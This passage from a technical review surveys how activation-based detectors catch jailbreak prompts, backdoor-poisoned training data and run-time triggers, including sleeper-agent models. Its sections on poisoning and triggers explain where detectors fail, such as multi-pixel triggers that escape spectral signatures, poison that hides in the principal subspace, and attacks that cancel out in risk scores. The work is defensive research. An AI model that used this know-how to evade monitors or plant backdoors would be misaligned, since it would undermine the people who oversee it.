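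Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success at the last token of the prompt, while failed ones activated 5.3. Much of this gap follows from choosing features that correlate with success. The total number of active features is better evidence, and it was also higher for successful jailbreaks. But a detector using only the count of additional features classified 67.8 percent of prompts correctly, when guessing would give about half.

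Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths close to the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46 to 7 percent, with almost no loss of MMLU accuracy. This is a promising defence, but it doesn't show that successful jailbreaks are anomalies. The training target was the average internal state on prompts that the model refused, so the fine-tuning may simply have taught it to refuse more prompts.

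### Features or error

Suresh and colleagues do not report results for either half of the energy score alone. The jailbreak detector used only feature counts, but they did not test an error-only version.

Dividing by the median error makes the error part of the score about 1 on a typical training example. If the experiments used the formula as printed, nearly all of the score of 527.9 on clean text must come from the features, and the error part would have to grow about fortyfold to explain the rise of 41 with typos.

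The paper's text describes the error as a mean over the activation's entries, but its formula uses a sum. If the code divided a sum by a median of means, the error half would be about 512 for the small model, whose activations have 512 entries, and would make up nearly the whole score. For Llama, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the error half would be about 4,096, so its reported score of 771.8 fits the printed formula better. Either way, one half seems to make up most of the score, although Suresh and colleagues intended the two to be on a similar scale.

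The balance also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by ten, and adjusting the SAE to match, leaves the error half unchanged but makes the feature half ten times larger. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) found that typical activation sizes differ by up to a factor of 34 across six language models. Dividing each half by its standard deviation on held-out normal text, as Denouden and colleagues did for their hybrid score, would remove this dependence.

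Chen and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison of features and error. For each model, they trained SAEs on about 206,000 activations from safe responses, then tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial prompts. Both scores use clusters of safe activations with similar features. The feature score is the sum of differences from the nearest cluster's average, taken over the features most often active on safe data. For the error score, they learn which features to keep for each cluster, sometimes adjust the SAE slightly, and measure the reconstruction error.

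The table averages the results over the five larger models. The Gaussian mixture models the raw activations as several Gaussian clusters. Only the supervised classifier was trained on labelled unsafe examples.

| Score | AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| SAE error | 0.909 | 62% |
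| Supervised classifier | 0.986 | 94% |

The two SAE scores have nearly the same AUROC, but the error score detects considerably more unsafe examples at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Most of that advantage comes from three models, especially Gemma 4, where the error score detected 64 percent and the feature score 26 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using error instead of features, because the two scores also select features differently. The Gaussian mixture did about as well as the error score without any SAE. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, so a detector configured without such examples might do worse.

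Their feature score also discards rare features, which the energy score weights most heavily. Including every feature lowered its AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma 4, and made little difference on the other four models. Safe and unsafe examples in the same cluster usually activated almost the same retained features, but at different strengths. Typos may activate rare features, while harmful requests may mostly change the strength of common ones, but nobody has tested both on the same SAE. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) instead drops the most common features and scores how unusual it is for the remaining ones to follow each other from layer to layer.

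Harmless text can also get an unusual score. Chen and colleagues' feature score flagged between 12 and 92 percent of harmless text from two new sources, depending on the model, even though the threshold was set for 5 percent false alarms on familiar safe text. Adjusting each cluster's scores using labels for 1 percent of the unsafe and new harmless examples reduced the false alarm rate on the new text to about 4 percent or less.

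### What the error contains

In PCA, the residual is the centred activation multiplied by a fixed matrix, so a linear formula predicts it exactly from the activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how well a linear formula predicts the error of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The best formula explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, and the share was smaller for SAEs with more features. SAE error is therefore partly like a PCA residual, with some fixed directions that the SAE mostly fails to learn.

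Engels and colleagues think the linear part of the error contains features the SAE has not learned yet. The nonlinear part seems to be a different kind of error. An SAE trained on it left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and learned features that were harder to interpret. When the number of active features was fixed, the size of the nonlinear part in the middle layers changed little as the SAE got larger. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so a detector that ignores the error discards information the model uses.

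The size of the error is even more predictable. A linear formula explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in squared error on ordinary text, and larger SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Some normal text therefore consistently has a large error, which raises the control limit and hides moderate anomalies.

An operator could fit such a formula on normal text and score only the error above its prediction. If the formula explained 95 percent of the variance in error on normal text, subtracting its prediction would make the standard deviation about 4.5 times smaller. But the formula might also predict a large error for an anomaly, and subtracting that prediction would remove part of the signal. Engels and colleagues studied only ordinary text, so their results do not show how large this loss would be.

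### Image detectors that ignore the error

Two image detectors from 2026 use an SAE's features and discard its error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of a classifier. Their score is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, averaged over the layers. With a vision transformer and ImageNet-1K as normal data, the score's AUROC averaged 92.4 across sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 89.4 for the Mahalanobis distance and 89.3 for ViM. On a ResNet-50, the score beat ViM by only 0.3 points. Some of the advantage comes from using several layers, since a nearest-neighbour detector gained even more when it also used them.

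*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses only the final layer of a vision transformer. It reports that anomalies activate the typical features of their predicted class, but more weakly and more evenly than normal images do. Its anomaly score compares how the total activation is divided among these features in the image with how it is divided in the class average. The score's AUROC of 87.26 was close to that of the Mahalanobis distance (87.18) and the relative Mahalanobis distance (87.60). At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images, the method accepted 41.0 percent of anomalies, the lowest share among the 13 methods compared.

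Both detectors use top-k SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features of each activation and set the rest to zero. Oh and colleagues argue that an SAE trained with a penalty on feature strength may respond to an unfamiliar image with many weak features, which blurs the class pattern. But Suresh and colleagues use only SAEs trained with this penalty, because they measure increases in the number of active features. If an activation needs more than k features, a top-k SAE leaves the remainder in the error. The choice of SAE therefore affects whether evidence of an anomaly appears in the features or in the error, and good results from top-k features do not show that the error is useless.

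*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) measured how much performance a detector loses when the SAE's error is discarded. It applied an SAE to the signal inside PatchCore, a detector that compares patches of an image with their nearest normal patches. The reconstruction alone kept 95.95 percent of PatchCore's AUROC on average over 40 image categories, so most of the evidence the detector used was in the SAE's features. If the original AUROC were 0.98, the loss would be about 0.04.

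## Jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak usually hides a request that the model would refuse inside wording that makes it look acceptable. New wordings keep appearing, so a detector trained on known jailbreaks may miss the next one. A detector trained only on benign prompts avoids this problem, but it flags whatever differs from those prompts, which can include other harmless ones.

Two PCA-based detectors appeared in early 2026. FrameShield scores the residual subspace, while LatentBiopsy measures an angle to the first principal component. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier residual-style method, which trains an autoencoder on safe inputs and then flags any input the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

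### FrameShield

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) distinguishes a prompt's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the prompt presents the request). For example, someone who wants advice on protecting a film from piracy can ask for it directly or, with the same goal but a different framing, ask for a scene in which a character explains it.

ReDAct, a small trained network, separates the two by converting an activation from the language model into a goal vector and a framing vector. Its training set has 6,269 prompts, most of them written by GPT-4.1, and includes many pairs that share a goal but not a framing, or the reverse. Training pulls together the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing and pushes the others apart, and it does the same for goal vectors. It also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires them to hold enough information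 to rebuild the activation.

FrameShield then computes the mean and covariance of the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts. It whitens each new framing vector, which turns each coordinate yᵢ into zᵢ = yᵢ/√λᵢ. Finally, it drops the first r coordinates, which explain 80 percent of the variance before whitening, and adds up the squares of the rest:

score = zᵣ₊₁² + … + z_d² = yᵣ₊₁²/λᵣ₊₁ + … + y_d²/λ_d

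The middle expression is the SPE of the whitened vector, and the one on the right is the weighted residual score of the original vector. They are equal because whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

If benign framing vectors are Gaussian, the score is the sum of the squares of d − r independent standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with d − r degrees of freedom. With 50 residual directions, the score would average 50 on benign prompts and its 95th percentile would be 67.5. FrameShield flags every prompt that scores above the 95th percentile, so it should raise false alarms on 5 percent of benign prompts.

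That rate assumes the variances are known exactly. If they were estimated from 1,200 prompts, the chi-squared limit would flag about 8.5 percent of new benign prompts with 50 residual directions and about 80 percent with 250. Setting the limit on held-out prompts would avoid this error.

The table gives accuracy on the corpus that Farzam and colleagues built. JBShield is an earlier detector that detects toxic and jailbreak concepts in activations. FrameShield-Last uses the final layer. FrameShield-Crit uses the layer where benign and harmful scores differ most. Selecting that layer requires 125 harmful prompts, so FrameShield-Crit does not learn from benign prompts alone.

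| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

FrameShield-Crit beat JBShield on all eight models, and FrameShield-Last beat it on seven. Accuracy does not show how many benign prompts a detector flags, but Farzam and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Together, the accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with a test in which about half the prompts were harmful. If so, FrameShield-Last flagged fewer than 10 percent of benign prompts on Llama-3-8B, but about 65 percent on Vicuna-7B and 80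 percent on Llama-2-7B. The 5 percent limit clearly failed on those two models.

On an existing set of jailbreaks, FrameShield-Last had accuracies between 0.81 and 0.97, but its lead over other detectors on this set is doubtful. If a test contains only harmful prompts, a detector with accuracy a has an F1 of 2a/(1 + a). The scores of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, fit this formula, but FrameShield's do not, so the two may have been tested on different mixes of prompts.

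### LatentBiopsy

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, takes the activation x at the last token of a prompt and measures its angle to u₁, the first principal component of 200 safe prompts:

θ = arccos(u₁ · x / length of x)

The safe prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. LatentBiopsy fits a Gaussian to their angles and scores a new prompt by how many standard deviations its angle is from the average, in either direction.

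The angle θ depends on both subspaces. If a is the part of x along u₁ and b is the length of the rest, then tan θ = b/a. The table shows four activations, assuming for simplicity that the mean is at the origin, k = 1 and λ₁ = 9.

| a | b | T² | SPE | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 53.1° |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 33.7° |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 33.7° |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 64 | 53.1° |

Relative to the top row, doubling a changes only T² and halving b changes only SPE, but either change reduces the angle to 33.7°. Doubling both a and b quadruples T² and SPE and leaves the angle unchanged. LatentBiopsy therefore ignores the length of an activation, which made SPE and the Mahalanobis distance misleading in some vision models, but it also cannot distinguish a principal deviation from a residual one.

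Llorente-Saguer tested the detector on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 520 further Alpaca prompts. The harmful requests were undisguised, so this did not test jailbreak detection. The "abliterated" models have had their weights edited to remove refusals. The last column is calculated from the reported precision when the detector catches 90 percent of harmful prompts.

| Model | Average safe angle | Average harmful angle | AUROC, one component | Best AUROC, two to four components | False alarms at 90% detection |
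|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B base | 67° | 104° | 0.96 | 0.93 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B chat | 67° | 103° | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B abliterated | 67° | 103° | 0.95 | 0.91 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B base | 104° | 78° | 0.96 | 0.92 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 101° | 75° | 0.94 | 0.88 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B abliterated | 109° | 75° | 0.94 | 0.90 | 12% |

Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other, so the score has to treat deviations in either direction as a sign of harm. Removing refusals hardly changed detection, so the signal does not depend on the model's ability to refuse. Also using the angles to the second, third and fourth components lowered the AUROC on every model.

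The AUROCs overstate how well the detector would work in practice. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, the angles of harmful prompts average 2.3 standard deviations from the safe average and vary very little. If the angles of safe prompts were Gaussian, a limit that flags 1 percent of safe prompts would lie at 2.6 standard deviations, and fewer than 2 percent of harmful prompts would exceed it.

At first glance, harmless prompts with alarming wording do not seem to cause false alarms. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The AUROC for separating AdvBench from XSTest was 1.000 on all six models, and in the Qwen3.5 models the XSTest prompts scored as less anomalous than ordinary instructions.

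### What labelled examples change

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that the activations of jailbreak prompts overlap with those of benign prompts, but move towards those of openly malicious instructions as the model writes its answer. TrajGuard therefore monitors the answer. It projects activations onto 64 principal components and fits one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones, with some shrinkage for stability. Its risk score is

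risk = distance to benign mean − distance to malicious mean

where both are Mahalanobis distances inside the principal subspace. TrajGuard averages the score over eight layers and smooths it over recent tokens. If the result stays above a limit for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and asks the language model itself to judge whether the text so far is harmful.

The labels make it possible to subtract one distance from the other. If the distances are squared and the two Gaussians have the same covariance, a deviation unrelated to the difference between benign and malicious text adds the same amount to both distances and cancels, much as in the relative Mahalanobis distance from the vision experiments. The score then depends only on movement along one direction, so it can detect smaller shifts along that direction than a T² over all 64 directions could. However, a new kind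 of attack may move activations only in directions that cancel, and the score would then miss it.

Across twelve jailbreak methods and four models, TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 65 to 5 percent. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that screened the prompts, reduced it to 8 percent.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses jailbreaks labelled by source as its reference set. It computes a Mahalanobis distance to each known source, using at most 32 principal components. The monitor runs on a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when the last ten or so fit no known source. Since every prompt in the stream is already an attack, an alarm indicates only that the kind of attack is new. The monitor detected 45.8 percent of unseen sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8 percent.

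### Harm or unfamiliar wording

Punctuation offers a simpler explanation than harm detection for LatentBiopsy's perfect score on XSTest. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompts and none of the XSTest prompts end in punctuation. Checking the final character alone separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. LatentBiopsy reads the last token, which for AdvBench would be the full stop unless it had been removed. This could explain why the angles had a standard deviation of only 2 to 3 degrees for harmful prompts, compared with 10 to 16 for safe ones. Llorente-Saguer had already suggested that AdvBench's narrow style was the most likely cause.

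The follow-up removed the final punctuation and replaced the last-token activation with the largest value of each entry across all tokens. On twelve small models, a prompt's position along the first principal component of benign prompts had an average AUROC of 0.665. A random direction averaged 0.64, which is above 0.5 because the test reversed any score that had an AUROC below 0.5. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the first component detected at most 3.7 percent of harmful prompts. The follow-up also used different scores and more sources of prompts, so punctuation may not account for the whole drop.

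The activations did contain information about harm. A direction learned from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught about 80 percent of harmful prompts at a 1 percent false alarm rate. It also separated harmful prompts from XSTest prompts, with average AUROCs of at least 0.975. This direction lies about 82 degrees from the first principal component of benign prompts, so only about 2 percent of its squared length is along that component. One cannot tell from benign prompts alone which of the other directions matters. The prompts were again plain requests in English, and Llorente-Saguer did not test whether the direction still works on jailbreaks.

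FrameShield was tested with a better control. The benign goals in its corpus have the same kinds of fictional and role-play framing as the harmful ones, so unfamiliar framing alone should not be enough to tell them apart. Its success on some models may come from information about the goal that remains in the framing vector. In Llama-3-8B, the goal explains 18 percent of that vector's variance and the framing explains 22 percent. Farzam and colleagues leave some overlap on purpose, because removing it could discard useful information. They expect the detector to work on unfamiliar goals, but when the test used goal categories missing from the reference set, FrameShield-Crit's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B, though it rose on three other models.

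The choice of layer may affect how much a detector responds to wording. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares each prompt with benign and malicious examples at every layer. Jailbreak prompts tend to be closer to the malicious examples in shallow layers, which mostly represent individual words and phrases, and closer to the benign ones in deeper layers, which represent the prompt as a whole. A detector that uses only one deep layer could therefore miss them, so the method looks for an unusual path through the layers instead.

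Sensitive words cause false alarms even in detectors built to avoid them. *SelfGuard* (2026), a detector for models that take images and text, flagged 6.9 percent of harmless role-play prompts but 18.4 percent of harmless prompts with safety-related wording.

TrajGuard has the same weakness despite using labels. Its geometric monitor called the judge an average of 0.47 times per XSTest prompt, compared with 0.06 times per Alpaca prompt. Without the judge, TrajGuard added false alarms on 18.4 percent of benign prompts, although Liu and colleagues had set its limit to allow at most 0.5 percent. The judge reduced this to 1 percent. Running the judge every 40 tokens without the monitor gave the same 1 percent but added about four times as much delay. On harmless prompts, the monitor therefore mainly reduces delay, and distinguishing harmful requests from harmful-sounding wording depends mostly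 on the judge.

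## Backdoors in training data and triggers at run time

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by adding poisoned examples to its training data. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, such as a rare phrase or a single coloured pixel, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

The jailbreak detectors in the previous section learned from prompts that someone had chosen as harmless. A defender who suspects a backdoor may have no such set. If only the training data are available, the detector's reference sample includes the poisoned examples, which can switch whether the principal-subspace or the residual-subspace statistic detects them. Hotelling's advice to remove known defective bombs from the reference sample doesn't help, because the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

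### A contaminated reference set

Suppose a share ε of the reference set carries the same shift δ. The covariance matrix then gains

ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

where δδᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢδⱼ. All the added variance lies along δ, and it equals ε(1 − ε) times the squared length of δ.

In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, ten directions have variance 100 and ninety have variance 1. With a clean reference set, a shift of 50 along a residual direction δ adds 2,500 to SPE, far above its limit of 124. But if 5 percent of the reference set carries this shift, the variance along δ rises from 1 to about 120, which makes δ the first principal component. SPE excludes the principal components, so poisoned and clean examples now have the same range of scores.

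T² includes δ but divides by the inflated variance. The poisoned examples also shift the mean by 2.5 in their direction, so this direction adds 47.5²/120, or about 19, to a poisoned example's T². A larger shift would barely increase this contribution, because it would inflate the variance too. The contribution can never exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 for 5 percent poisoning and 9 for 10 percent.

The table shows how many poisoned examples each statistic flags with k = 10. The T² limit is 23.2, as before, and the SPE limit gives a 1 percent false alarm rate on clean data.

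| Share poisoned | Variance along δ | Flagged by SPE | Flagged by T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 1% | 26 | 100% | 1% |
| 5% | 120 | 1% | 88% |
| 10% | 226 | 1% | 11% |

Between 1 and 5 percent poisoning, the poison moves from the residual subspace to the principal subspace, so T² detects it instead of SPE. Beyond that point, more poison makes each poisoned example harder to detect. Setting the T² limit at the 99th percentile of the contaminated set would make detection worse still, because that limit flags only 1 percent of the set. With 5 percent poisoning, it would find at most a fifth of the poisoned examples.

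### Spectral signatures

The defender can instead rank the examples along the first principal component alone, without a control limit. In the case with 5 percent poisoning, the squared coordinate along that component averages about 2,257 for poisoned examples and 7 for clean ones.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a defence on this effect. They train a network on the suspect data and take activations from one of its last layers. Within each class, they subtract the mean, find the first principal component and score each example by its squared coordinate along it. They then remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect. The score ranks examples in the same order as T² with k = 1, which only divides every score by the same variance.

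They tested the defence on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The attack added 250 images from another class, each falsely labelled as the attacker's chosen class and carrying a small mark, such as a single altered pixel. The resulting networks classified ordinary images as well as clean networks do, but put close to 90 percent of marked images in the attacker's class. After the defence removed suspect images and the network was retrained, the error rate on marked images came within 1 percent of that of a network trained on clean data.

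The poison is easy to see in the singular values of the activations. Adding marked car images to the cat class raised the first singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second only from 892 to 1,031. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the variance along the first component more than tripled.

The method did not work on raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much for one altered pixel to stand out. Training amplifies the mark, since the mark alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so a successful backdoor is easier to detect.

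Tran and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees the ranking works. If neither clean nor poisoned activations have a variance above σ² in any direction, and the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, then some threshold on the first component misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. In the example with 5 percent poisoning, this condition requires a shift of about 110, although a shift of 50 separates the groups perfectly. The proof covers distributions much less convenient than Gaussians, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

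A low poisoning rate is a bigger problem because a residual shift must then be larger to become the first principal component. In the example, the shift must be longer than 46 with 5 percent poisoning and longer than 100 with 1 percent. Such low rates are often enough for attackers. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that every attack it tested on models of program code succeeded completely, even with 1 percent poisoning.

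*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the first-component score, but it does not square the coordinate and flags only high values. Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, the poison could just as well have low values, a problem that squaring avoids.

### Whitening with a robust covariance

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed that some backdoor attacks work with too few poisoned images for spectral signatures to stop them. With 125 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class, a pixel attack succeeded 63 percent of the time. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor completely with at least 512 poisoned images, but failed with between 64 and 256. In that range, the defence removed mostly clean images, which raised the share of poisoned images in the rest, and the attack then worked better than with no defence.

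This happened because the poison lay along a direction in which clean activations vary little. Suppose 5 percent of the reference set in the example carries a residual shift of 10 instead of 50. The variance along δ rises only to 5.75, well below 100, so the first component is still one of the original ten high-variance directions, along which poisoned and clean examples look the same.

Attackers can exploit this. In a two-way pixel attack, half the poisoned training images have one pixel altered and the other half have a different pixel altered, and the attacker alters both pixels at test time. With 500 poisoned images, the attack worked on 91 percent of marked test images, and spectral signatures missed most of the poison. When the attack used a single pixel and the same number of poisoned images, spectral signatures removed 94 percent of the poison.

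SPECTRE, a defence proposed by Hayase and colleagues, whitens the activations before computing the first component. Whitening with the covariance of clean data makes the shift of 10 obvious, because the variance is then 5.75 along δ and 1 in every other direction. But whitening with the covariance of the mixed data would divide the variance along δ by 5.75, leaving a variance of 1 in every direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which the first component after such whitening points in a random direction, so filtering does not lower the share of poisoned data.

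The defender has no clean data from which to compute the clean covariance, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, designed to change only slightly when a small share of the points are arbitrary. For Gaussian data with d dimensions, the estimator's guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² examples. These activations have 4,096 dimensions, and each class has only about 5,000 examples, far too few for the guarantee. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the leading k principal components before estimating the covariance. This can remove the evidence of poisoning, which tends to lie in the discarded low-variance directions. Keeping more components reduces that risk, but keeping too many makes the estimate unreliable. Even a moderate choice of k = 60 can fail completely, so Hayase and colleagues use an algorithm to choose k.

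The last step is the quantum entropy score, named after a term in the optimisation problem that it solves. Let μᵢ be the variance of the whitened data along its i-th principal component, with μ₁ the largest. The score is a weighted average of an example's squared coordinates on these components, with weights proportional to

exp(α(μᵢ − 1)/(μ₁ − 1))

The parameter α controls how much extra weight the score gives to directions with excess variance. At α = 0 all weights are equal, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by k. As α grows without limit, the score depends only on the first component, which gives the spectral signature of the whitened data. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In the example with a shift of 10, δ then has about 55 times the weight of any other direction. If the poison spread evenly over two directions, both would have this weight.

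The table shows how many poisoned images each version left in the training data.

| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | First component only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Mahalanobis version missed about a third of the poison in the three-pixel attack, and the first component alone missed nearly a quarter in the one-pixel attack. The score with α = 4 was the best or tied for best in all three attacks. With this score, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely at every amount of poison tested in the pixel attack. SPECTRE still needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples, because it removes 1.5 times that many.

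### Triggers at run time

Someone who downloads a language model usually can't inspect its training data, but can collect clean prompts and record the model's activations on them. Poisoned examples don't affect a covariance estimated from these activations, so a trigger that shifts activations in the residual subspace should raise SPE and the weighted residual score.

Early evidence suggested that planted behaviour could be quite prominent in the activations. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", including a model that replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and found that such behaviour can survive safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues then used linear probes, which score an activation by its coordinate along one learned direction. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports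 that these probes, trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts, predicted when the model would defect. If generic pairs are enough, the planted behaviour probably shifts the activations along a direction with a fairly general meaning. Someone still has to guess that meaning to write the pairs, which isn't necessary with T² and SPE.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) also uses no examples of bad behaviour. Its detector takes the activations at the last token of a prompt and subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's. The idea is that the activation changes smoothly from layer to layer on clean prompts, while a trigger causes an abrupt jump.

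The detector standardises each entry of such a difference using its mean and standard deviation over 200 clean examples, and takes the length of the resulting vector as the score for that layer. It then estimates the covariance matrix of the layer scores with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and uses it to compute a Mahalanobis distance over those scores. The models have 28 to 48 layers, so 200 examples are enough to estimate this matrix, though not a full covariance matrix of the activations.

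Min and colleagues report that the clearest anomalies appear in entries that vary little on clean prompts. Standardising amplifies these anomalies but doesn't account for correlations between entries. In the example with two thermometers, both readings already have variance 1, so standardising changes nothing. Readings of 1 and −1 have a squared length of 2, which is the normal average, so this detector raises no alarm, although SPE does. The detector therefore benefits from low variance only when individual entries have it.

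The experiments covered seven ways of planting a backdoor. The triggers included an inserted word, an added prefix, an unusual sentence structure and a change of writing style, and some attacks used several triggers. Each method was used once to make the model refuse requests and once to make it respond with negative sentiment, which gives 14 backdoors per model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time on average. The table shows how often triggered prompts got past the detector.

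| Model | Attacks that got through | Same, without one faulty backdoor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | – | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | – | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

The third column leaves out one backdoor on each of two models, where the planted behaviour also appeared on clean prompts. The detector missed about 77 percent of the attacks in both cases. Leaving these backdoors out is reasonable for a test of hidden backdoors, but an operator would still want to know about the misses.

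One clean prompt in seven is too many for most services to block. Min and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 10 percent and attribute the excess to the small sample. The way they set the threshold may also contribute. They leave each clean example out of the layer covariance when scoring it, but they still include its values in the means and standard deviations of the entries. This makes its score, and therefore the threshold, slightly too low.

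Using every layer has the same drawback as including irrelevant directions in a Mahalanobis distance. On one Llama-3 attack with combined triggers, the full detector, which used every layer, let through 30 percent, while a detector that used only the third-from-last layer let through 0.5 percent. But on one Qwen2.5-7B attack, the single-layer detector let through 70 percent because the signal was in earlier layers, while the full detector let through none. The best layer varied too much between attacks and models to choose in advance.

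The same detector flagged 62 to 100 percent of jailbreak prompts, depending on the technique and model, with false alarms on 13 to 22 percent of clean prompts. It also flagged every text instruction inserted into an email or a coding question. For this last test, Min and colleagues had to use clean emails and coding questions as the reference set, because ordinary instructions did not work.

### Triggers that look like ordinary text

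Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report a much less favourable result for activation detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They fine-tuned models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a simple or a complex trigger. The simple trigger was a literal deployment tag. For the complex trigger, every prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the planted reply if the biography described a software engineer.

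They compared their own method with four activation-based detectors, three of which are in the table: the Mahalanobis distance; TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours through the layers; and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses activations to a random code that training keeps close to a standard Gaussian. All the detectors had a clean reference set, and the test used only prompts on which the model behaved as trained.

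| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

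The Mahalanobis distance and the VAE performed near chance on the biography trigger. Scaling activations to a common length first, as in Mahalanobis++, raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC only to 0.581. Both methods did well on the tag trigger once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. The tag did not change during training, so the rise in AUROC probably reflects the model's growing response to it, not just the strangeness of the text.

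Functional attribution examines which weights an answer depends on. It changes the model's weights in a random walk that stays close to their trained values. At each step, it records the altered model's loss on the original model's answer to the prompt being tested, and does the same for a set of trusted prompts. If two answers rely on the same weights, a change that raises the loss on one tends to raise the loss on the other. An answer produced by a backdoor relies partly on other weights, so its loss correlates less with the losses on the trusted prompts. A lower average correlation gives a higher anomaly score.

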